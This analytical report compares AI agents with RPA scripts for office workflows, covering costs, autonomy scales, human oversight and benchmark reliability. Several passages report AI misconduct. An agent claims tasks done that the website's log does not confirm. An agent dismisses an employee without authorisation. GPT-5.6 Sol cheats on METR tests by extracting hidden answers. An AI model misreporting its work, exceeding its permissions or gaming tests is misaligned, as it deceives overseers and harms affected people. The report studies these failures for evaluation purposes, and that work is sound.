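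A broken selector usually stops a bot, but an agent that can't handle a page may still report that it has finished. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the website's event log. One agent reported finishing all its tasks, but the log confirmed only 59% of them. An agent that keeps going on a changed page can therefore save a developer some repair work but create more work for whoever checks the results.

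### How many runs pay for a script

A script generally costs more to build and repair, and an agent costs more each time it runs. The volume at which they cost the same is:

break-even volume = extra cost of building and repairing the script ÷ extra cost of each agent run

In the breast-imaging study, the agent cost $0.187 per report and the script cost $0.030, a difference of $0.157. If building and repairing the script costs $3,000 more than doing the same for the agent (an assumed figure, since Schulz and colleagues did not measure it), the break-even volume is 3,000 ÷ 0.157, or about 19,100 reports. The script is cheaper only above that volume. A clinic that fetched 71 reports a week, the number in one round of the study, would take more than five years to reach it. A laboratory network that handled 1,000 a day would take under three weeks.

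The break-even volume depends heavily on the $3,000 extra cost. It would be about 6,400 reports if the extra cost were $1,000, and about 191,000 if it were $30,000, which is nearer to what the hospital in the earlier case study spent on its bot. If the agent's price fell by half, the break-even volume at $3,000 would rise to about 47,000 reports.

Scripts also need repeated repairs. If each repair costs $300, a script has to fetch about 1,900 reports between repairs to recover that cost. If portal changes break the script once a quarter, it would have to fetch more than 600 reports a month.

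These figures leave out the cost of correcting mistakes, which can easily exceed the cost of computing. The agent made 11 more wrong decisions than the script over 142 reports, or about one for every 13. If an employee who costs $30 an hour needs ten minutes to find and fix each one, the agent's extra errors add about $0.39 per report, more than double the $0.157 for computing. That lowers the break-even volume from 19,100 to about 5,500. Better models could reverse this, since an agent that made fewer mistakes than the script would save staff time.

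The invoice exercise gives a similar picture. UiPath took 225 minutes longer to set up, which comes to $225 for a developer at $60 an hour. Each agent run cost about $0.28. If a UiPath run costs nothing, the two break even after about 800 runs, or 3,200 invoices. But four in ten agent runs failed. If redoing a failed run takes five minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, the script pays for itself after about 180 runs, or 700 invoices. (These sums ignore UiPath's licence fees, which would favour the agent.)

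### Combining scripts and agents

A company can combine scripts and an agent in the same workflow. The agent in the breast-imaging study included a good deal of ordinary code. The model logged in, searched for the patient, listed the relevant exams and opened them. A fixed tool then checked the text for signs of a pre-operative letter and captured the PDF, while other code tracked which exams the agent had already fetched. The prompt told the model not to extract reports itself, because that was slow and used much of the run's text allowance. The extra errors probably arose in the steps left to the model, such as listing the exams, though Schulz and colleagues did not trace them.

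The reverse arrangement is a fixed program that calls a model for particular steps, as ProAgent's workflow did. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, compared three ways of reading 5,680 invoices, many of them poor scans. Code that searched for fixed text patterns got only 20% of the key fields right, such as the invoice number, date and total. Claude Opus 4.5, called once per invoice, got 80%. A program that Claude had written in advance, and which called the model only to extract the fields, also got 80%. (Trooskens and colleagues put the gap between the patterns and the model at 80 percentage points, but their own table gives about 60.)

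The combined program scored 80% on the individual lines of the invoices, against 75% for the model alone. It was also faster on a typical invoice, at 2.7 seconds against 6.3, but retries on about a tenth of the invoices raised its average to over 10 seconds. The fixed program made the order of the steps predictable without reducing accuracy. But one key field in five was still wrong, so a company would need people to check the results under either design.

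Trooskens and colleagues describe a program that decides whether an insurer will cover a drug. A model extracts facts from the doctor's notes, such as the diagnosis and a blood-sugar reading, and fixed code applies the insurer's criteria. The code sends the case to a person if the reading is outside the medically plausible range, but it would not catch a wrong reading within that range.

If every step is predictable, a model can write the whole script and isn't needed to run it. On 400 simple tasks that involved choosing a function and filling in its values, Trooskens and colleagues' system used about 9,600 tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for models, to write a program. Calling the model directly used 552 tokens each time, so writing the program took fewer tokens overall after about 17 uses. That is far below 19,100 because it counts only tokens and leaves out the human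 work of specifying the workflow and supplying examples with known answers. Of the 400 programs, 16 ran without an error but gave wrong results, and tests using those examples caught them before deployment. Several of the researchers work at a company, XY.AI Labs, and may have an interest in the method.

A script written by a model can still break when a page changes. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) proposes calling the model back only when that happens. The model first writes a list of steps, which a person reviews and ordinary software then runs. If the software can't find a button, it stops and sends the changed page to the model, which supplies a new selector but doesn't change the order of the steps. In Chundru's tests, the model produced a usable list in 101 of 110 attempts, for less than ten cents each. Chundru estimates that running a five-step workflow 500 times with an agent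 would cost $150.

However, Chundru did not test the repair step. He also gives no data for his claim that major redesigns happen only once or twice a year, and the hospital's record system changed every quarter. His company, Selfotix, has a commercial interest in the approach.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a further difficulty with automatic repair, using scripts that test software. Without an independent statement of the correct result, a model can't reliably tell a real repair from a change that merely lets the script finish. Suppose a supplier's form replaces "Net total" with "Amount before tax" and "Amount due". If a model attaches the bot to "Amount due", the error goes away but the bot enters the wrong figure on every invoice. Someone has to check the repair unless fixed code compares the amount with the contract.

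A company can also start with an agent and turn it into a script once the steps stop changing. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) reports on a platform that did this for sequences of steps that had worked reliably in production. Over eight months, costs fell by more than 70% while the volume of work doubled. This was one organisation with no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. People still review the final code.

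In *Robotic process automation (RPA) and agents with BPMS to increase autonomous capability*, Jorcín, Delgado and Calegari tried three RPA products that now include agents (UiPath, Microsoft Power Automate and Automation Anywhere), first with a basic bot and then with a bot combined with an agent. They rated the products' features but did not compare success rates.

In a product of this kind, the script can handle the ordinary cases and pass only the exceptions to an agent. This would add little to the cost of a script alone. At the prices in the breast-imaging study, passing 5% of the reports to an agent would raise the average cost per report from $0.030 to about $0.039 ($0.030 + 0.05 × $0.187). The agent would handle cases that RPA leaves to people, such as an invoice with no contract number, so each one it got right would save a person some work. But the script has to detect the exceptions.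 When the script in that study picked the wrong frame, it saved the wrong document and went on to the next exam, so it would not have called the agent.

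## What autonomy means and how it is graded

Autonomy can mean what an agent is able to do without help, what an organisation permits it to do, or what it actually does from day to day. People could therefore use the word "autonomous" for agents that do very different amounts of the work. For example, an agent that receives only the invoices a script can't handle might suggest a contract to a clerk, or it might find the contract, enter the figures and pay the supplier.

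Suppose an agent can take an ordinary invoice from email to payment. Its owner lets it enter invoices but not pay them, and the clerks, who don't trust it yet, retype half of its entries. A benchmark would measure the agent's ability and the IT department could look up its permissions, but only the office's records would show how little it does alone.

An agent's permissions can be narrower or wider than its abilities. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that could construct a valid order for a broker but has no permission to place it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, although they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. An agent can also exceed its permissions. In the handbook tests by Panavas and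 colleagues, one agent dismissed an employee without the authorisation the handbook required.

### Early scales of automation

Attempts to grade autonomy are much older than language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea equipment. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the machine does the whole task. At levels in between, the computer acts only if the person approves, or acts unless the person stops it in time. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. They never intended the levels to guide design, although critics complained that the levels gave no such guidance.

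A single level of autonomy doesn't suit the invoice workflow well, since an agent may read every invoice alone while a person handles every payment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with this by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. An invoice agent might rank high on the first two, because it collects the documents and compares the amounts by itself, but low on the last two, because a clerk decides whether to pay and releases the money.

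Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. The clerk in this example still makes every decision, but she now bases each one on a comparison she did not prepare. If the agent picked the wrong contract, her decision may be wrong too, even though the scale shows that step as fully manual.

### Five roles for the user

A more recent scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names each level after the user's role. The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. It illustrates the levels with an agent that has to report on the economic impact of generative AI, keeping the agent's model, tools and computer the same throughout. The invoice agent can illustrate the levels in the same way.

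| Level and user's role | What the user does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | A clerk processes the invoice and asks the agent to find the contract |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent enters the figures while the clerk queries a price, and the clerk can edit the entries |
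| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent does the work but asks the clerk how to treat an unusual charge |
| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent decides how to treat the charge and prepares the payment, which the clerk approves |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down | The agent pays the supplier without asking |

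Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user in both. In the economics report example, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a choice for developers, and they don't think higher is always better. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for tasks with many minor decisions. They doubt that level 5 is worth the risk in most cases, though it might be if the agent works in a sealed test environment or if human intervention would make the result worse.

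Changing a setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can remove the need for a reviewer while barely changing what the agent can achieve. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined whether Codex could bring about 599 outcomes that involve some kind of authority, and whose participation each one required. Codex could reach 597 in its "Ask" and "Auto" modes and all 599 in "Full Access". In Ask and Auto, 279 of the 597 outcomes (47%) required a reviewer as well as the agent, whereas in Full Access the agent could reach every outcome alone. The 47% describes a test set, so it doesn't measure how often Codex would stop for review in everyday use.

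Other scales use the same numbers for different things, so a buyer needs to know which scale a vendor means by "level 3 autonomy". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several. In one by Morris and colleagues, the AI at level 3 is an equal collaborator. In another, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a level 3 system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. *Agents of Chaos* uses a scale by Mirsky, in which a level 3 agent must be able to recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. *Data Agents* (2026) borrows its levels from the standard for self-driving cars, and its level 3 agents build and run data pipelines under supervision. The scales also use the same names differently, with "consultant" referring to the user at Feng's level 3 but to the AI at Morris's level 2.

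The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes levels of autonomy instead of numbering them. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. With a human in the loop, it proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone's involvement.

### Ability and permission on separate scales

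Many of these scales combine what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), grades the two separately, with C for capability and A for allowed autonomy.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces a result when called | Does single tasks when a person calls it |
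| 2 | Helps people make decisions | Gives advice, and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and completes a task that a person has defined | Carries out a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within set limits, with no approval of single steps |
| 5 | Runs and adapts an entire operation | Runs an operation under policies set beforehand |

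Reviewers grade capability first, and the result caps the autonomy they may allow, so a C3 system can get A3 at most. Reviewers then consider the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable, and choose the highest level they think acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil runs two systems below their caps. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has C4 capability because it can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair from a single request. The company allows it only A3 because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use, so a supervisor approves consequential repairs. Zheng and colleagues note that the system could also run at A2, where it would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year.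 It has C3 capability but only A2 permission, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

An organisation can therefore raise or lower an agent's permissions without testing its abilities again. But two examples, both graded by the company that designed the scheme, don't show that the scheme leads to better decisions. Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how closely different reviewers would agree on an agent's level.

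The cap also fits simple software poorly. An RPA bot has almost no capability in this sense, so it would presumably get C1 and could run only when a person called it, but companies let bots work through queues unattended. Feng and colleagues allow for this by accepting that an agent of modest ability can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

### Freedom within a frame

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by researchers from universities and companies, proposes "framed autonomy". The organisation sets a frame of rules and restrictions instead of listing approved steps, and the agent chooses freely within that frame.

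A fixed rule set specifies the actions to take. In the manifesto's example, a university rejects late assignments. A fixed procedure might tell the software to look up the student's name and number, record them in a database and then send an email. A frame could replace these steps with one prohibition on deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent may then send the email before or after it updates the database, or find some other way to comply.

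A frame for invoices might forbid the agent from entering an amount that differs from the contract or from paying without a second person's approval. If an invoice has no contract number, the agent can search the contracts by supplier, look through old emails or write to the supplier, because the frame forbids none of these.

This flexibility makes omissions in the frame more serious. If payments above $5,000 need approval and the frame doesn't mention instalments, an agent could pay a $7,000 invoice in two parts without approval. A bot would do this only if somebody had programmed it to.

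How well a frame limits an agent also depends on how it is enforced. Calvanese and colleagues describe a purchasing process in which staff and agents can create and pay orders only through a central system that enforces approval by a second person, so an agent can't bypass that step. If the frame exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent may break it, as many did in the handbook tests. The manifesto lists how organisations should write frames, and how software should enforce them while agents run, as still open research questions.

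### How to establish an agent's level

One way to measure an agent's autonomy is to read the code that runs it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They looked at the orchestration code, which passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. Three researchers graded each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how well users can see what it is doing.

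Some aspects of autonomy are easy to determine. For example, AutoGen's human-input setting has three values. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, one set to "terminate" continues until it gets a stop command, and one set to "never" runs without waiting for human input. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, and eight got the highest grade for actions because they could run arbitrary code.

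Even this setting can mislead. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An application can also have one agent that talks to the user while others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues found this arrangement in two applications, but graded human involvement as high in one and low in the other. They don't explain the grades, but the reason may be that the person was the main source of input in the first and only a fallback in the second.

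The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in AutoGen's code. Code inspection takes few resources and can be done before an agent does any harm. It shows what the developer has set up, so it is mainly evidence of what the agent is permitted to do.

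Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact, and propose observing runs instead. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user offers approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the target. The help it needed determines its level. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies could run tests like this and certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

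Under this procedure, the grade seems to depend partly on ability, which it was supposed to exclude. One agent may need help because its developers made it stop and ask, and another because it can't do the work. Both would get a low level, although the second might run for hours in a real office without asking anyone anything. The grade also depends on the tasks and success rate the evaluators choose.

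### An approver who never refuses

Neither method shows whether the people in the workflow use their control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft written partly at the non-profit MLCommons, addresses this directly. It divides autonomy into five tiers, from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

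Suppose a bank claims T2 for a payment agent, but the approver clicks "yes" within two seconds every time. At T2, a person's judgement is meant to determine whether each payment goes ahead. If the person approves everything unread, the same payments go out as if nobody were there. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can earn money alone is not much more dangerous than one that needs a single easy approval to do it.

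The bank could reply that its approver never refuses a proposal because the agent is never wrong, and this is possible. If 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, a batch of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no errors (0.99 to the power of 200). If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 82%. With a good agent, even a very careful approver may go months without refusing a proposal, so a lack of refusals is weak evidence of carelessness.

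Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest measuring not only refusals but also how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit a proposal, and whether the screen shows exactly which account or record the action will affect. They also suggest planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If an approver stops only 2 of 20 planted errors and real errors are about as easy to spot, the approver is missing about nine in ten real errors. Such tests matter because people who supervise a competent system tend to become less attentive.

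T3 may be too high a grade for the bank's agent. A T3 agent asks for help when it is unsure, but an agent built to get approval at every step may not be able to tell when it needs help. In that case, neither the agent nor the approver would stop a bad payment.

The bank's claim is still accurate in one sense, because the agent's permissions haven't changed and it is not allowed to pay without approval. But finding out how much work the approver does, or how much protection she provides, requires looking at what happens in practice.

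### Cases that strain the scales

An agent that spends all night renaming 10,000 invoice files may look highly autonomous because it runs for hours without help, but its running time mostly reflects the number of files. Feng and colleagues say that a similar agent, which only does large numbers of calculations in the background, has high autonomy but low agency (the capacity to act intentionally) because it has only one tool. Cihon and colleagues describe other evaluations that grade autonomy by how long a task would take a person. The renaming agent might rank low on these because renaming one file takes a few seconds.

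The human intervention rate, one of the measures Lassiter and Bent list, is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in. It can understate the importance of a single irreversible payment. If an agent enters 999 invoices and a person steps in only to approve one large payment, the rate is 0.1%. If the agent made the payment alone, the rate would be 0%. Whether a person approves that payment may matter more than everything else the agent did that month, yet it changes the rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

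*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer services, avoids this by grading a system on the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. An agent that investigates faults but can't change anything stays at the same level even if it gets better at choosing what to look at. By this rule, a single unapproved payment would set the invoice agent's level, even if the rest of its work were harmless data entry.

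Hsu and colleagues grade actions separately from autonomy, in twelve classes ordered largely by how hard they are to undo. Reading records comes first, and moving money is near the end. Judged by actions alone, they consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The less autonomous of the two is the more dangerous. (Access to sensitive data could make the reading agent riskier.)

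The scales differ most when one agent supervises another. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI. An invoice agent that gets every payment approved by a second agent is therefore at level 4, although no person is involved. On the OECD's scale, the human is out of the loop. In Codex, a person is the reviewer in Ask mode, and another language model is the reviewer in Auto mode. *AuthorityLens* counts two parties in both modes, although only Ask mode takes up a person's time.

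One has to grade the whole system to find out how much human work is left, and doing so can also change the capability grade. In ExxonMobil's data system, each component agent has C3 capability, but together they reach C4. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so together they can carry out an action that none of them could alone.

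Even applications with the same total score can differ greatly. If the grades from Cihon and colleagues count as 1, 2 and 3, AutoTx and h2oGPT both score 11 out of 15. AutoTx never consults the user, but it has only preconfigured tools and runs in a protected container. By contrast, h2oGPT consults the user about when to stop, but it can run any code and has access to the internet and the machine it runs on. A company worried about unsupervised work would prefer h2oGPT, while one worried about damage to its computers would prefer AutoTx.

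Hsu and colleagues record the tier alongside the setting in which the agent works, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it, rather than combining their results into one score. For an invoice agent, the record might show that the agent enters invoices from known suppliers without approval, prepares payments but cannot access the function that releases them, and sends invoices without a contract number to a clerk. It could also show that a second clerk approves each payment and caught 18 of the last 20 planted errors.

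## How reliably agents finish a workflow without help

An agent that processes invoices alone saves a clerk's time only if it finishes each invoice without a mistake. This is harder in long workflows because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil the whole result.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. The agent then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

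| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

To complete 95% of its 50-step workflows, an agent needs to be about 99.9% reliable at each step, which means roughly one mistake in 1,000 steps.

ECLAIR, the GPT-4 prototype built by Wornow and colleagues, allows a rough check of the formula. Its workflows averaged 8.7 steps. With written instructions, it proposed the correct next action 92% of the time, so the formula predicts that it would complete 48% of the workflows (0.92 to the power of 8.7). It completed 40%. Without instructions, the formula predicts 20%, and it completed 17%.

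This close match is partly luck. The 92% doesn't include whether the agent then clicked in the right place. In the separate grounding test, even the best model did that only about 70% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 64% per step, for which the formula gives a workflow success rate of only 2%. Either the agent clicked more accurately in the live runs, or it recovered from many of its bad clicks. Also, with only 30 workflows, a true success rate anywhere between about 25% and 58% could plausibly have produced the same result.

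Agents can correct some of their mistakes, which the formula does not account for. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and try again, losing only a little time. If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, lasting errors remain in only (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps. With p at 99% and r at 90%, that is one step in 1,000 instead of one in 100, and the success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%.

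An agent can't repair every mistake, though. It can't take back a payment, and a mistake it doesn't notice can cause others. For example, if it picks the wrong contract, it will compare every amount on the invoice with the wrong prices.

Mistakes may also cluster on a few difficult cases. If most of them occur on blurry scans from three suppliers, the agent processes the other suppliers' invoices with few errors and completes more invoices than the formula predicts.

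### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. This makes agents easier to compare than counting steps does, because one agent may need ten clicks for something another does with a single tool call. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. To find these, METR gives the model software tasks with known human times and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026).

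On the older set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its success rate would halve every 289 minutes and would still be 80% at about 93 minutes (289 × log₂ 1.25). This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, and Opus 4.5 did worse than it predicts on short tasks and better on very long ones. The likely reason is that length is only one of the things that make a task hard, so the model can fail a twenty-minute task that contains something it can't do, yet finish a ten-hour task that is straightforward.

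An office would care more about the length of tasks that an agent completes 95% or 99% of the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that there are no data at those levels and that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's two horizons with the type of curve METR uses gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes.

That estimate is shaky because it depends on the exact shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models and found that METR's curve fits poorly for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. The 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than the 2-minute ones, so in that range a small change in a model's success rate can greatly change its estimated horizon.

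Newer models have much longer 50% horizons, but the measurements are very uncertain.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
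| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

To place a model on its scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR researcher David Rein says of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's report on Mythos Preview and Sol. Choices in the analysis therefore matter more than they used to. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

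The GPT-5.6 Sol result, which METR (2026) published in June, depends mainly on how one scores cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. It normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Leaving them out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the confidence interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it doubts that Sol is far ahead of other leading models. (It tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR states that this did not change its conclusions.)

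For office work, it makes sense to count cheating as failure. If an agent marks an invoice as "matched" without opening the contract, a person still has to compare the two.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from METR's updated tests, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but are weaker where the work requires judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

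A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can process invoices unattended for 12 hours. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's tasks, software scores the result, the model deals with no other agents, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. An invoice agent may have to write to suppliers, and one wrong payment can be expensive. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the difference shows up in practice. By his account, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's results predicted.

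### Tests on office and computer work

Benchmarks of computer use come closer to an office workflow. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, November 2025) tested five models on 226 tasks. On simple tasks, such as choosing a date from a calendar, the models succeeded 67% to 85% of the time, compared with 97.9% for people. The complex tasks included copying data from a spreadsheet into a form and working in imitations of business software such as SAP and Salesforce. On these, the models succeeded 9% to 19% of the time, compared with 61.2% for people who had never used the applications.

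Cristescu and colleagues work at UiPath, an RPA vendor that tested its own agent alongside the others. They attribute the lower success on complex tasks to fundamental limits in how the models remember and plan, but errors that compound from step to step could produce a similar drop. If a complex task is like six simple ones in a row, a model that succeeds on 67% of simple tasks would complete 9% of complex ones (0.67⁶). If it is like ten, a model that succeeds on 85% of simple tasks would complete 20% (0.85¹⁰).

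Models have since become good at short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a verified edition of OSWorld, an older benchmark in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, has 108 much harder tasks. The median one takes a person about 1.6 hours.

In one workflow, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, find the right amounts in receipts, emails and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email that changes the claim may arrive while the agent is working. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before submitting.

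Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark produces two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed 20.6% of tasks.

Somebody has to find the errors in an expense claim that is 55% right, so it doesn't save 55% of the work. Partial scores like this are easy to confuse with completion rates in announcements. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but according to Steel.dev, which tracks published results, that is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra finishes 72.6% of tasks.

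| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of the tasks |

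The full completion rate has roughly doubled since June, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the developers revised the tasks in August and companies use different subsets and graders. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 twice on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, both times at maximum effort with the same tools. The two scores are 13 percentage points apart, and the company does not explain the difference.

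The gap between the two scores also shows that mistakes are spread unevenly across tasks. An agent with the same independent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would need to pass about 94% of them to complete 20.6% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 completed that many while passing only about 55% of its checkpoints, so it must have done some tasks perfectly and others very badly.

In the June tests, agents still completed far fewer of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models compared completed any that take longer.

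The agents were mostly competent at clicking and coding. They failed because they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to fixing mistakes, so better error recovery might raise completion rates considerably, as the earlier calculation suggests.

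Failed runs also cost money. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed. A person earning $30 an hour would do the median task for about $48. According to Steel.dev, Simular, which co-developed the benchmark, reports that its own agent fully completed 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per task. That is about $56 per completed task, which is close to the cost of a person but excludes the cost of checking which runs succeeded.

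Agents get similar or lower scores on tests of business work. On Snorkel AI's benchmarks, the best agents succeeded on 18.4% of tasks in revenue operations, 25.1% in finance and 30.5% in insurance underwriting. Snorkel sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still need it. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, scored 17.1%, according to figures from Anthropic's release reproduced by Tabbit. Progress is fast, but at these scores people would still have to finish or redo most of the tasks.

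### Whether an agent succeeds every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. A stricter measure is to run each task several times and count only the tasks the agent completes every time.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in how often they succeed on every attempt at a task. Suppose each agent attempts every task eight times. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest would succeed all eight times on 60% of them. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the task, would do so on only about 1.7% (0.6⁸).

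Real agents seem to fail erratically on some tasks and consistently on others. The agent in Průcha and colleagues' invoice exercise succeeded in only six of ten identical runs, and the one in the breast-imaging study missed reports in the first round but not in the second. On the original OSWorld, however, repeated attempts helped surprisingly little. Cristescu and colleagues cite scores for Agent S3 of 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% with the best of ten. The extra attempts turned only about a fifth of the failures into successes, so the agent probably failed on many of the remaining tasks every time, unless the method for choosing among the attempts overlooked some good ones.

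Published scores can hide this variation. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic reported the average of five runs for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, while Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon. A company that uses an agent to process real invoices can't pick the best of three runs unless it can tell which one is right.

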